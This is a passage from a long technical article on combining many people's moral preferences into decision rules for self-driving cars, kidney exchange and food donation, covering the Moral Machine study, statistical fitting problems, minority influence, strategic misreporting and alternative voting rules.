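The theorem applies to votes generated by a single model. Averaging has combined the preferences of 1.3 million people, who disagree with one another, into those of one noisy voter, so it is unsurprising that most voting rules can select the same option. The theorem does not establish whether the original voters would have chosen that option.

Three voters are enough to show that they might not. They face the choice between three jaywalkers and one lawful pedestrian, and their weights for number and legality are as follows:

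| Voter | Weights | Score of a (jaywalkers) | Score of b (lawful pedestrian) | Probability of choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.999 |
| Second | 0.5, 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.159 |
| Third | 0.25, 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.159 |
| Averaged weights | 0.92, 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.42 | 0.631 |

The first voter prefers sparing the jaywalkers (a) by 3 points, while the other two prefer sparing the lawful pedestrian (b) by 1 point each. A majority vote across the three voters' models therefore selects b. Allowing for noise does not change this result, because the mean probability of choosing a is only about 0.44, so the mean profile also favours b. However, averaging the models' weights gives a the higher score, because the first voter's 3 points outweigh the other two voters' combined 2, and the car spares the jaywalkers.

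The theorem holds here, but it applies to the votes implied by the averaged model, not those implied by the voters' own models. The averaged model implies that 63% of voters prefer a, while the voters' own models put the figure at 44%. Every sensible rule would therefore pick a from the first set of votes and b from the second. Voting rules hardly differ when there are only two options, so the outcome depends entirely on the averaging, which the theorem does not cover.

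A vote and a sum of utilities measure different things, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a limit on how far a Borda winner can fall short of the option with the highest total utility. The average could be defended on the grounds that strong preferences should count for more than weak ones, but only if the weights measured how much each voter cares. The first voter's 3 points mean that the model expects her to pick a 99.9% of the time, whereas it expects each of the others to pick b 84% of the time. They do not show that she cares three times as much. If her weights were half as large, she would still pick a 93% of the time, but the averaged weights would favour b, so a small difference in how consistently one person answers would decide who dies.

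Noothigattu and colleagues criticised the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues for treating choice probabilities as a measure of benefit to society. Averaging voters' weights also treats consistency as a measure of value, though less directly.

They suggest losing less information by summarising the electorate with a few models instead of one. In the example, one model could represent the first voter and another the remaining two, with twice the weight, and b would win. But the theorem would no longer apply, so the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all, and the calculation might be slower.

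*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system for distributing donated food, which keeps every voter's model and has the models vote on each delivery. The system has few voters and doesn't need to make split-second decisions. Two designers of the car algorithm worked on it, and the paper acknowledges that the car algorithm's summary of its voters' models came "with possibly significant loss to accuracy".

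### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step and the averaging step separately. For the learning step they used simulated voters, because real voters' true weights can't be known. In the main version, 20 voters had preferences over ten features, and each test case had five options. The researchers ran one Borda count with the voters' true weights and another with the weights the program had learned. The two counts picked the same winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. Guessing would have matched 20% of the time.

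They then varied the set-up, one element at a time:

| Simulated test of learning | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Adding voters helps because some of the errors in their weights cancel out, while adding features hurts because the same answers have to determine more weights. The 20-feature version is closest to the Moral Machine, which has 23 features, but Moral Machine voters made fewer than half as many comparisons each as even the voters in the first column.

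To test averaging, the researchers gave the program the simulated voters' true weights. The averaged model picked the same winner as the Borda count in up to 93.9% of cases, and agreement was highest in the largest electorates. The way the researchers generated the voters helps explain the small loss from averaging, which they called surprising. They scattered the voters' weights evenly around a common centre, and in a large electorate of this kind, the majority always prefers the same option in any pair as the averaged model does. In the jaywalker example, by contrast, one voter prefers one option by a large margin and two prefer the other by small margins. The simulation had no systematic imbalance of this kind.

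Real electorates may be lopsided, so the test on the Moral Machine data is more informative. The program learned weights for all 1.3 million voters and averaged them. To simulate a vote, the researchers repeatedly picked a voter at random, used that voter's model to generate a ranking, and ran a Borda count on the rankings. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same winner as the simulated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options. Agreement fell gradually as they added options, to 95.1% with ten.

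These figures suggest that conflicts like the one over the jaywalkers are rare in this data set. They don't distinguish remaining mismatches that were near-ties, where little depends on the outcome, from those in which a clear majority lost.

These results also don't show that the car would do what people want 98% of the time. The comparison is between the average of the fitted models and a vote among those same models, so the two could match even if the program had misjudged every voter. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they could not run the first kind of test on the real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in a new dilemma.

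A model's predictions can be compared with people's own answers to the dilemmas they judged. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million Moral Machine answers to dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians. They fitted one set of weights to everybody's answers, with a value for each type of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. This model correctly predicted 75.6% of held-out answers. A neural network, which could combine the features in any way, correctly predicted 76.8%.

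About one answer in four went against the single set of weights, mostly because people disagree. Agrawal and colleagues also tried predicting the more common answer to each dilemma. This was right for only 80.4% of answers, and that figure is slightly too high because they tested the predictions on the same answers they had used to make them. Compared with this upper limit, the simple weights do well. But the weights came from one fit to the pooled answers. Noothigattu and colleagues built their rule by averaging 1.3 million individual fits, so the result is only indirect evidence about that rule.

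### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

The individual fits are the weakest part of the system. One of the 23 weights cannot be determined, however many questions a voter answers, because the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 character counts. For example, adding 0.1 to the weight of every character type and subtracting 0.1 from the weight of the total leaves every score unchanged. This redundancy doesn't harm the predictions, but there are still 22 weights to learn from about 14 answers.

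With so few answers, very different weights can explain the same voter's choices. Suppose we know only that a voter chose to save three jaywalkers over one lawful pedestrian. Perhaps he cares only about numbers, with a weight of 1 for each life and 0 for legality. Or he may care a great deal about legality but even more about two extra lives, with a weight of 3 for each life and 5 for legality, which gives the jaywalkers 9 points and the lawful pedestrian 8. If the car had to choose between one jaywalker and one lawful pedestrian, the first voter would be indifferent, while the second would almost certainly spare the lawful one.

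There may also be no best set of weights. Weights of 1 and 0 give the voter's answer a probability of 0.977. Doubling them raises it to 0.99997, and doubling them again brings it even closer to 1. Although the log-likelihood has no false peaks, it has no maximum in this case because it keeps rising as the weights grow.

Statisticians call such data separable, meaning that some set of weights contradicts none of the answers. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (Tang and Ye, 2019), the condition for avoiding the problem with either the Thurstone-Mosteller or the Bradley-Terry curve is that every set of weights other than all zeros conflicts with at least one answer. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) notes that this condition never holds when there are fewer observations than weights.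 The likelihood then either keeps rising towards a ceiling it never reaches or is flat in some direction, in which case infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well.

Slightly more than 22 answers per voter would not be enough. According to a classical result that Chardon and colleagues cite, if someone answers at random, the chance of a finite best fit reaches one half only when there are twice as many answers as weights, here 44. Voters with firm preferences must answer even more questions. For the Bradley-Terry curve, Chardon and colleagues prove that the required number of answers grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the strength of the preferences. Their proof assumes that features follow a bell curve, so it is only a rough guide for features such as counts of girls and dogs. The reason more answers are needed doesn't depend on that assumption. More consistent voters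 give fewer conflicting answers, and those conflicts keep the estimated weights from growing without limit.

The size of a voter's weights determines her influence on the average. In the jaywalker example, the outcome depended on whether the first voter would choose option a 99.9% or 93% of the time. Fourteen answers are too few to tell which is true. Someone with a 93% chance of choosing her favoured option in each of 14 similar dilemmas has a 36% chance of choosing it in all of them, which would make her answers identical to those of someone who never wavers.

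The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. The penalty keeps the weights finite, and it sets them to zero, or close to it, where the voter's answers contain no information about them. But the programmer chooses the strength of the penalty, and that choice partly determines how much each voter counts. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their fits as maximum likelihood and mention no penalty. If there was none, the size of a consistent voter's weights would depend on when the software stopped searching.

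They acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few to model individual voters accurately, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Their simulations give this some support, since doubling the number of voters made the results more accurate, and the Moral Machine had far more than 40 voters. An error that inflated everyone's weights by the same factor would also be harmless, because it would not change which option scores highest. But uneven errors do not cancel out. If the program inflates the weights of consistent voters more than those of inconsistent voters, and the two groups tend to favour different options, adding more voters of the same kind will not correct the average.

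### Borrowing information from other voters

Other voters' answers are also evidence about what a voter values. If nearly everyone values children highly, she probably does too, even if none of her questions involved a child. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) builds this idea into a hierarchical model. Noothigattu and colleagues cite this model as a way to reduce the shortage of data.

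The model first replaces the characters with 18 more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor". This lets answers about one character inform predictions about others. It then assumes that the weights of all the voters in a group, such as a country, come from a shared normal distribution:

weights of voter i ~ Normal(group mean, group covariance)

The group mean describes the typical member. The covariance describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For instance, people who value infants highly may also value pregnant women highly, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The same kind of curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula turns a member's weights into the probability of each answer. The program estimates the group mean, the covariance and each member's weights together, to find values that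 make the voters' answers probable without placing any member implausibly far from the rest.

A simplified calculation with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the group mean is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a voter's own answers point to a weight of 3, with a standard error of 1. The model weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance, so the group counts four times as much as the voter's answers:

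(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4

If she had answered ten times as many questions, her answers would count ten times as much, and the estimate would be about 2.4. A voter's weights therefore start close to the group's and move toward the ones that best fit her own answers as she answers more questions. The weights also stay finite, because very large ones would be too improbable under the group's distribution.

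Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on a sample of 10,000 Moral Machine players who had finished a session of 13 dilemmas. They trained it on the first eight answers from each of up to 128 players at a time and predicted the other five. It outperformed a model that used the same weights for everybody and one that fitted each player separately. Its accuracy improved as they added players, while the separate fits did not improve because each used only one player's answers.

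The model's predictions also gave some indication of which choices people found hard. Among 1,727 American players, decisions took longer when the model's predicted probability was near one half. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence that the model captures something about how people resolve dilemmas.

The improvement depends on the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) tested this assumption in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*. They simulated voters who answered eight questions each, gave the hierarchical model the correct mean and covariance for the group, and varied how skewed the voters' weights were. The hierarchical model beat separate fits every time. But when the weights were skewed, a neural network that treated all voters as the same person predicted individual answers better than the hierarchical model. Giving the network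 eight answers from each voter to adjust its predictions made no significant difference, which suggests that eight answers contain little usable information about how a voter differs from others.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) found a similar sensitivity in real data. Sivill rebuilt the model with answers from a German study in which people drove through dilemmas in virtual reality, and it predicted 82% of their decisions. The predictions improved when she loosened the assumptions about how closely people's weights cluster around the group's and how strongly the weights are related, which suggests that the original assumptions were too tight. Adding participants' views on general principles, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, raised the accuracy to 85.5%, though the result varied considerably between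 subsets of the data.

Kim and colleagues did not combine the voters into a decision rule, but regarded the method of Noothigattu and colleagues as a natural complement. If the car uses averaged weights, the combination is straightforward, because the estimated group mean is already close to the required average. If each voter's model casts its own vote, the borrowing can misrepresent voters with unusual views. In the example above, the voter's answers pointed to a weight of 3, but the model gave her 1.4. If such a voter answers only a few questions, her model will vote much like everyone else's, and she would need to answer many more before it voted like her.

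## What theory says about minorities, strategic answers and other voting rules

A program that learned every voter's weights perfectly would still have to combine them. Noothigattu and colleagues had their car use the average, which does not serve all voters equally well. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how often a minority gets its way under averaging, both when everyone answers honestly and when people misreport their views to get a better result.

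### A minority that wins less than its share

The model divides the population into two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preference vector. The minority's share of the population is α, which is less than half. All vectors have length 1, so they differ only in direction and nobody gains influence through larger weights. The options' features come from a distribution that is the same in every direction.

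How often the groups disagree then depends only on the angle between their vectors. A voter with vector β prefers x to y if β·(x − y) is positive, so each vector splits the possible differences x − y into two halves. If the vectors are θ degrees apart, the groups disagree when x − y falls in either of two opposite wedges, each θ degrees wide. A random difference falls in one of these wedges with probability 2θ/360, or θ/180. The groups therefore disagree on half of all dilemmas if their vectors are at right angles, and on all of them if the vectors are opposite.

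The averaged vector lies between the two. If its angle to the majority's vector is φ, the system decides against the majority in φ/180 of all dilemmas, and the minority wins exactly those. Therefore

minority's share of disputed cases = φ / θ

Suppose 70% of people care only about how many people a car spares, and 30% care only about whether those people are crossing legally. With one feature for each concern, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.7, 0.3). The average is 23.2° from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputed cases, or about 26%. The shortfall grows as the groups move apart:

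| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

Feffer and colleagues computed such shares numerically, but trigonometry shows that the minority always gets less than its proportional share. By the law of sines, sin φ / sin(θ − φ) = α/(1 − α). If the result were proportional, φ would equal αθ and the left side would be sin(αθ) / sin((1 − α)θ). But the sine of an angle grows more slowly than the angle, so the smaller angle has the larger sine relative to its size, and this ratio is greater than α/(1 − α). The true φ must therefore be smaller than αθ.

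When the majority's and minority's vectors are averaged, the parts that oppose each other cancel, and most of what remains comes from the majority. A minority of 30% moves the average's direction furthest from the majority's when the two vectors are about 115° apart. At wider angles the average moves back towards the majority, so the minority loses influence as it disagrees with the majority about more cases.

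Averaging still gives this minority more influence than an ordinary vote on each dilemma, in which the majority would win every dispute. Under averaging, the minority wins when the gap between its two scores is more than 7/3 times the majority's gap.

### What each group gains by misreporting

Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any vector of length 1 in order to make the final rule agree with its true preferences as often as possible. The majority can always get exactly the rule it wants. If m is its true vector and d is whatever the minority reports, the majority reports

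(L·m − α·d) / (1 − α)

and chooses the number L so that the result has length 1. In the average, the term −α·d cancels the minority's contribution and leaves L·m, which points in the majority's true direction. In the example, the majority would report (0.90, −0.43), pretending to prefer jaywalkers to people who cross legally. The average becomes (0.63, 0), and the car ignores the traffic law altogether.

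The minority is too small to do the same. It can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. For a minority of 30%, this limit is 25.4°. If the majority stays honest, that minority's best lie raises the share of disputes it wins from 26% to 28% when the groups are 90° apart, and from 12.5% to 17% when they are 150° apart.

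When both groups misreport, the outcome may settle at a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that one exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is below

180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α))

For a minority of 30%, the limit is about 155°. In equilibrium, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true vector, and the majority reports one tilted 25.4° away from its true vector in the opposite direction. The average then points exactly along the majority's true vector, so the majority wins every disputed case. The reports (0.90, −0.43) and (0, 1) in the example are such an equilibrium, and the minority wins none of the disputed cases instead of 26%.

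When the angle between the groups exceeds the limit, no pair of reports is stable. Suppose the groups are 170° apart. To offset the minority's pull, the majority leans 25.4° the other way, so far that the minority does better by pulling from the opposite side. The minority switches, the majority has to lean back, and the minority switches again. The limit falls as the groups become more equal in size, to 138° for a minority of 40%.

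### Which assumptions matter

Feffer and colleagues used uniform groups to make the analysis clear, but they argue that the variety within real groups would not remove the problem. How serious it is depends on the angles between real voters. At 30°, a minority of 30% loses less than half a percentage point, which hardly matters. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, found that countries usually have very similar preferences over randomly drawn options in the style of the Moral Machine, so the angles between countries are probably small. Individuals may be much further apart, but each player gave only about 14 answers, which is too few to show it.

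The assumption about features matters because, in reality, the number of people is a whole number and a crossing is either legal or not. With average weights of 0.7 per life and 0.3 for legality, one extra life outweighs legality, so the minority, which cares about legality, wins none of the disputes. If the group sizes are reversed, the weights are 0.3 per life and 0.7 for legality, and it takes three extra lives to outweigh legality. The minority, which now cares about numbers, would win half the disputes if they involved one, two, three or four extra lives equally often. A group's influence therefore depends partly on how the designer scales the features and on which dilemmas come up.

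To work out which false answer to give, the majority also has to know the size of the minority and what the minority will report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate, because anyone who knows the group sizes and the direction of the average has a reason to push it towards their own group's preference. But one voter among a million barely moves an average, and players of an online game had little reason to expect that a car would ever use their answers. Strategic voting is more plausible in a small organisation whose members know each other's views and will be affected by the result.

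Real respondents answer comparisons rather than report vectors of weights, but this gives little protection against misreporting, because a respondent can answer every question as someone with different weights would. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when people's comparisons are used to train an AI system, a single respondent can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

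### Medians and random dictators

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. According to Feffer and colleagues, the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of all voters' weights for each feature, is strategyproof against individuals but not against groups that coordinate. For example, someone whose weight for a feature is already above the median cannot raise the median by reporting a higher one.

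The median is worse than the average for the minority, however. More than half the population reports the majority's weight on every feature, so the median equals the majority's vector, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Taking the median one feature at a time can also produce weights that don't represent any voter's preferences. If three voters have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which gives the car no basis for choosing between outcomes.

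Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no respondent can gain by lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of respondents. As a compromise, they propose a method that combines a median of the fitted weights with cautious estimates. It is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best possible average welfare as respondents and answers increase, but the proof assumes that the system can adjust its average result on each feature independently. In a moral dilemma the features are linked, since sparing the larger group may mean sparing the jaywalkers.

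Random dictatorship picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences. Lying is pointless, because anyone who is picked would want their true preferences applied. A minority of 30% can expect to win 30% of disputes, whatever the angle between the groups. But if the draw happens only once, the minority has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and otherwise wins none. A new draw for each case would bring its share close to 30% over many cases, but two identical accidents could then have different victims by chance. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who objected that the method leaves too much to chance and that one person's preferences should not settle major decisions.

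### Giving minorities their turn

Noothigattu and colleagues suggested summarising the electorate with a few models. This preserves the minority's view but doesn't by itself give the minority any power. If one model has 70% of the votes and the other has 30%, the larger one wins every dispute. To win some disputes, the minority needs a voting rule that takes other decisions into account.

Chandak and colleagues study rules that treat a series of cases together. They require that if α% of the voters agree with each other in every case, those voters approve of at least α% of the decisions. Proportional approval voting is one of the rules that meet this requirement. It gives a voter 1 point for the first decision she approves of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and it picks the series of decisions with the highest total. Suppose 70 voters disagree with the other 30 in each of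 ten cases. An eighth win for the majority would add 70/8 = 8.75 points, while a third win for the minority would add 30/3 = 10. The majority therefore wins seven cases and the minority three.

To try this on the Moral Machine data, Chandak and colleagues fitted a model to each of 197 countries and used the models to vote on the countries' behalf. They also trained one combined model on 100 answers from every country. They ran 100 rounds, each with 100 options chosen to provoke disagreement. The combined model made the same decision as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84% of rounds, so pooling equal numbers of answers did not produce decisions that reflected the countries' views proportionally. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. However, the combined model was trained on pooled raw answers, so this is only indirect evidence about averaging.

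Proportional rules also have drawbacks. Proportional approval voting requires all the cases to be known in advance, which is impossible for a car. Chandak and colleagues analyse another rule that decides one case at a time, but it gives groups a weaker guarantee. No proportional rule is strategyproof. If a rule takes past decisions into account, who dies in one crash may depend on who won the last dispute, which would be hard to explain to the victim's family.

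A different kind of average might avoid that. In the model of Feffer and colleagues, the share of disputes decided the minority's way is a ratio of angles, so a vector 30% of the way round from the majority's direction to the minority's would decide exactly 30% of disputes the minority's way. Baharav and colleagues propose an "angular mean" of the voters' vectors, designed to make decisions proportional while keeping a single set of weights, so that identical cases get identical decisions.

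### Voting afresh on predicted ballots

Virtual democracy has the voters' models vote on each new case instead of averaging them. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules' results are least likely to change when the models mispredict how people would rank the options.

They assume that each predicted ranking is the voter's true ranking plus random mistakes that follow the Mallows model. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order and φ is now a noise level between 0 and 1 rather than an angle. Two options are more likely to be swapped by mistake if they are close together in the true ranking.

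This imbalance can mislead any rule that follows pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order, as Copeland's rule does. A small version of the counterexample by Kahng and colleagues has three options:

| Share of voters | True ranking | Predicted to prefer x to y (φ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | x, y, z | 67% of them |
| 45% | y, z, x | 24% of them |

In this example, 55% of voters actually prefer x to y. The larger group ranks x just above y, and the models mispredict a third of those voters. The smaller group ranks y first and x last, so the models mispredict only about a quarter of them. The predicted support for x is 0.55 × 67% + 0.45 × 24%, or about 47%, and y wins. Adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. More accurate models reduce the problem but don't remove it. If they order neighbouring options correctly 90% of the time, a true majority of 54% for x still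 becomes a predicted minority.

The Borda count picks y here whether it uses the true or the predicted rankings. Per 100 voters, the true rankings give y 145 points, x 110 and z 45. Swapping two neighbouring options in one voter's ranking changes each option's score by only one point, and the separate mistakes of many voters tend to cancel. Kahng and colleagues prove that if the average Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also simulated 100 voters ranking 40 options, with true rankings scattered around a common one. At noise levels up to 0.3, no pair of options changed places. At higher levels, reversals quickly became rarer as the gap between the scores widened.

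This robustness only means that the Borda count's own result stays the same. In the example, even with perfect predictions, it rejects x, the first choice of 55% of voters, and picks the favourite of the other 45%, which the majority ranks second. The Borda count can find such compromises only when there are at least three options. With two, it is a majority vote, so a uniform minority loses every time.

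The proof also assumes that the voters' models make mistakes independently of one another. If all the models lack a feature that people care about, they will err in the same direction, and adding voters won't correct the error. Feffer and colleagues also point out that the Borda count doesn't necessarily discourage strategic voting.

### Policies that a society could accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding which options a society should consent to, leaving the final choice among those to a later stage. Each voter scores the options and lists the ones they find acceptable. The authors give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

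One way to protect minorities is to give groups of voters a limited veto. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. Under the basic rule, that share must exceed 100% minus the group's share of the voters, so 30% of voters can block an option they find unacceptable if they all prefer more than 70% of the options to it. A refined rule, the approval-weighted veto core, instead uses the ratio of the group's size to the number of voters who accept the option. If 30 voters object and 50 accept, the ratio is 0.6, so the objectors need to prefer only 40% of the options to it. If 70 accept, they need to prefer 57%. The refined rule also excludes every option that most voters find unacceptable.

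In one test, Dong and colleagues simulated 60 elections with 137 countries as the voters. They fitted 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers and generated 100 random policies, each also a list of 24 weights. In half of the elections, a country accepted the 20%, 30% or 40% of policies that scored highest on its weights. In the other half, it accepted the policies that agreed with it on most of the dilemmas about which it had a strong opinion.

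One of the comparison rules accepts a policy if its average score across countries exceeds the countries' average acceptance threshold. Each score is a weighted sum of features, so a policy's average score equals its score under the averaged weights, and the rule is closely related to averaging.

| Rule | Elections in which it let through a policy most countries rejected | Lowest support for a policy it let through (median) | Policies let through without unanimous support, per election |
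|---|---|---|---|
| Majority acceptance | 0 of 60 | 52% | 27 |
| Average score | 5 of 60 | 58% | 26 |
| Basic veto | 60 of 60 | 28% | 34 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 of 60 | 61% | 26 |
| Approval-weighted veto, then removal of clearly worse policies | 0 of 60 | 100% | 0 |

Every election contained at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted, and the rule in the last row of the table selected only these policies. None of the rules, including the average score, selected a policy that a group of countries could have blocked under the basic veto. So on this data, averaging did not override a minority in Dong and colleagues' sense.

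The result was different for kidney allocation. Dong and colleagues took the weights of 301 people from a survey about who should receive a kidney, and used 100 simulated patients as the options. In 27 of 60 elections, the average score accepted at least one patient whom a group of voters could have blocked under the basic veto. Majority acceptance did so in 37 elections. The approval-weighted veto never did, because its definition rules this out.

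Unanimity among 137 countries is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. In 24 dimensions, most random policies point in almost unrelated directions. By the angle formula of Feffer and colleagues, a policy that barely makes a country's top 20% would agree with that country on only about 55% of random dilemmas, and even the country's favourite among 100 random policies would agree on about two thirds. The researchers also derived acceptance from the fitted weights rather than asking the countries' players what they would accept. Treating each country as one voter hides the disagreements inside it. Dong and colleagues also assume that voters answer honestly, so they do not examine the incentives to misreport.

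Unlike an average, a veto that excludes a policy also identifies a group that rejects the policy and the alternatives that all of the group's members prefer. A designer could still average the voters' weights, then check whether any group could block the resulting rule before using it in a car or a hospital.

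## Systems built for kidneys, food donations and hospital beds

Three research projects have applied these methods to problems that hospitals and charities already face, namely how to allocate kidneys from living donors, donated food and intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. The projects differ in whom they asked and how much weight they gave the answers.

### Kidneys from living donors

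Freedman and colleagues started from the software that runs kidney exchanges. It treats each patient and their incompatible donor as a pair and looks for loops in which every donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient. It then picks the set of loops that helps the most patients, but often several sets would help the same number. For example, if one pair has a type A patient and a type B donor, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor, the first pair can swap with either of the others but not both. Technical details of the software then determine which patient is left out.

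The researchers used moral judgements only for choices like this one. In a first survey, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each named four patient characteristics that morally ought to count in a kidney policy and four that ought not to. Workers listed age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. They listed health habits such as diet and drug use 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. Having dependents was a distant fourth, and the researchers kept only the top three. The survey instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

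For the second survey, the researchers gave each characteristic two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These values produced eight types of patient and 28 pairs, and each of 289 new workers judged all 28. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each type, setting the highest score to 1.

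| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
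| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

A second fit, with one weight per characteristic, gave similar scores. In that model, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. (The published table prints several of these scores beside the wrong patients, but only one arrangement is consistent with the model.)

The adapted software runs twice. The first run finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. The second considers only plans that reach this number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The software therefore always chooses a loop of three pairs over a loop of two, regardless of the patients' scores.

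Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The standard software found a match for about 62% of patients of every type. When the survey scores were used to break ties, the overall figure was still about 62%, but the most favoured type got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

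### Why a 0.9 chance does not mean nine times the value

A patient whose score is nine times another's has a 0.9 chance of being chosen over them, so the scores reflect how often people choose a patient, not how much stronger they think that patient's claim is. Suppose two patients are identical except that one would live a week longer with the kidney. Nearly everyone might choose that patient, which could push the ratio of the scores above 100, even though everyone considers the difference tiny. If half the population thought one patient had a vastly stronger claim and half thought the other did, the ratio would be 1.

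The top score in the table is 361 times the bottom one. But every question offered one kidney to one of two people, so no respondent said that one young, healthy patient should come before two old, sick ones, let alone 361. Freedman and colleagues therefore refused to accept fewer transplants in order to treat patients with higher scores.

The size of the scores can still affect a tie-break, because the software adds them up. Suppose one plan saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another saves two patients of the second type. The survey scores add up to 1.003 for the first plan and 0.472 for the second, so the software chooses the first. The researchers also tried evenly spaced weights that kept the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. With those weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so the software chooses the second plan.

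Such reversals hardly mattered in the simulations, where each type of patient was matched at nearly the same rate under both sets of weights. The match rates depended mostly on the order of the types, at least with eight types and a simulated pool. This partly answers Noothigattu and colleagues' criticism of the study.

A single set of scores also hides disagreement. The software always ranks a healthy young light drinker above a healthy young heavy drinker, although some respondents chose the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) instead fits a bell-curve distribution of weights to the same answers. Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the program draws one set of weights from the distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population and don't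 reflect the actual donor's views.

Over 50 simulated runs, recipients under the new program had an average rank of 3.24 among the eight types according to the drawn weights, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three programs matched about 62% of patients. Part of the new program's advantage is built into the measure, which ranks recipients by the same weights the program used to choose matches. Unpopular types got kidneys more often than under the single set of scores, because the program sometimes drew an unusual set of weights. The drawback, as with random dictatorship, is that chance decides whose views apply.

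No exchange has adopted either version. Freedman and colleagues presented their study as a proof of concept and advised against using its weights on real patients. They wanted patients, donors and surgeons to take part first, and the people making the judgements to have expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to non-profit organisations such as shelters and food pantries. A dispatcher chooses the recipient of each donation and may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but its staff did not know how much extra driving that was worth.

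In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved. They worked for a year with three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who answered together as one. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and they usually did not know how the food reached them. Staff of pantries and shelters represented their interests instead.

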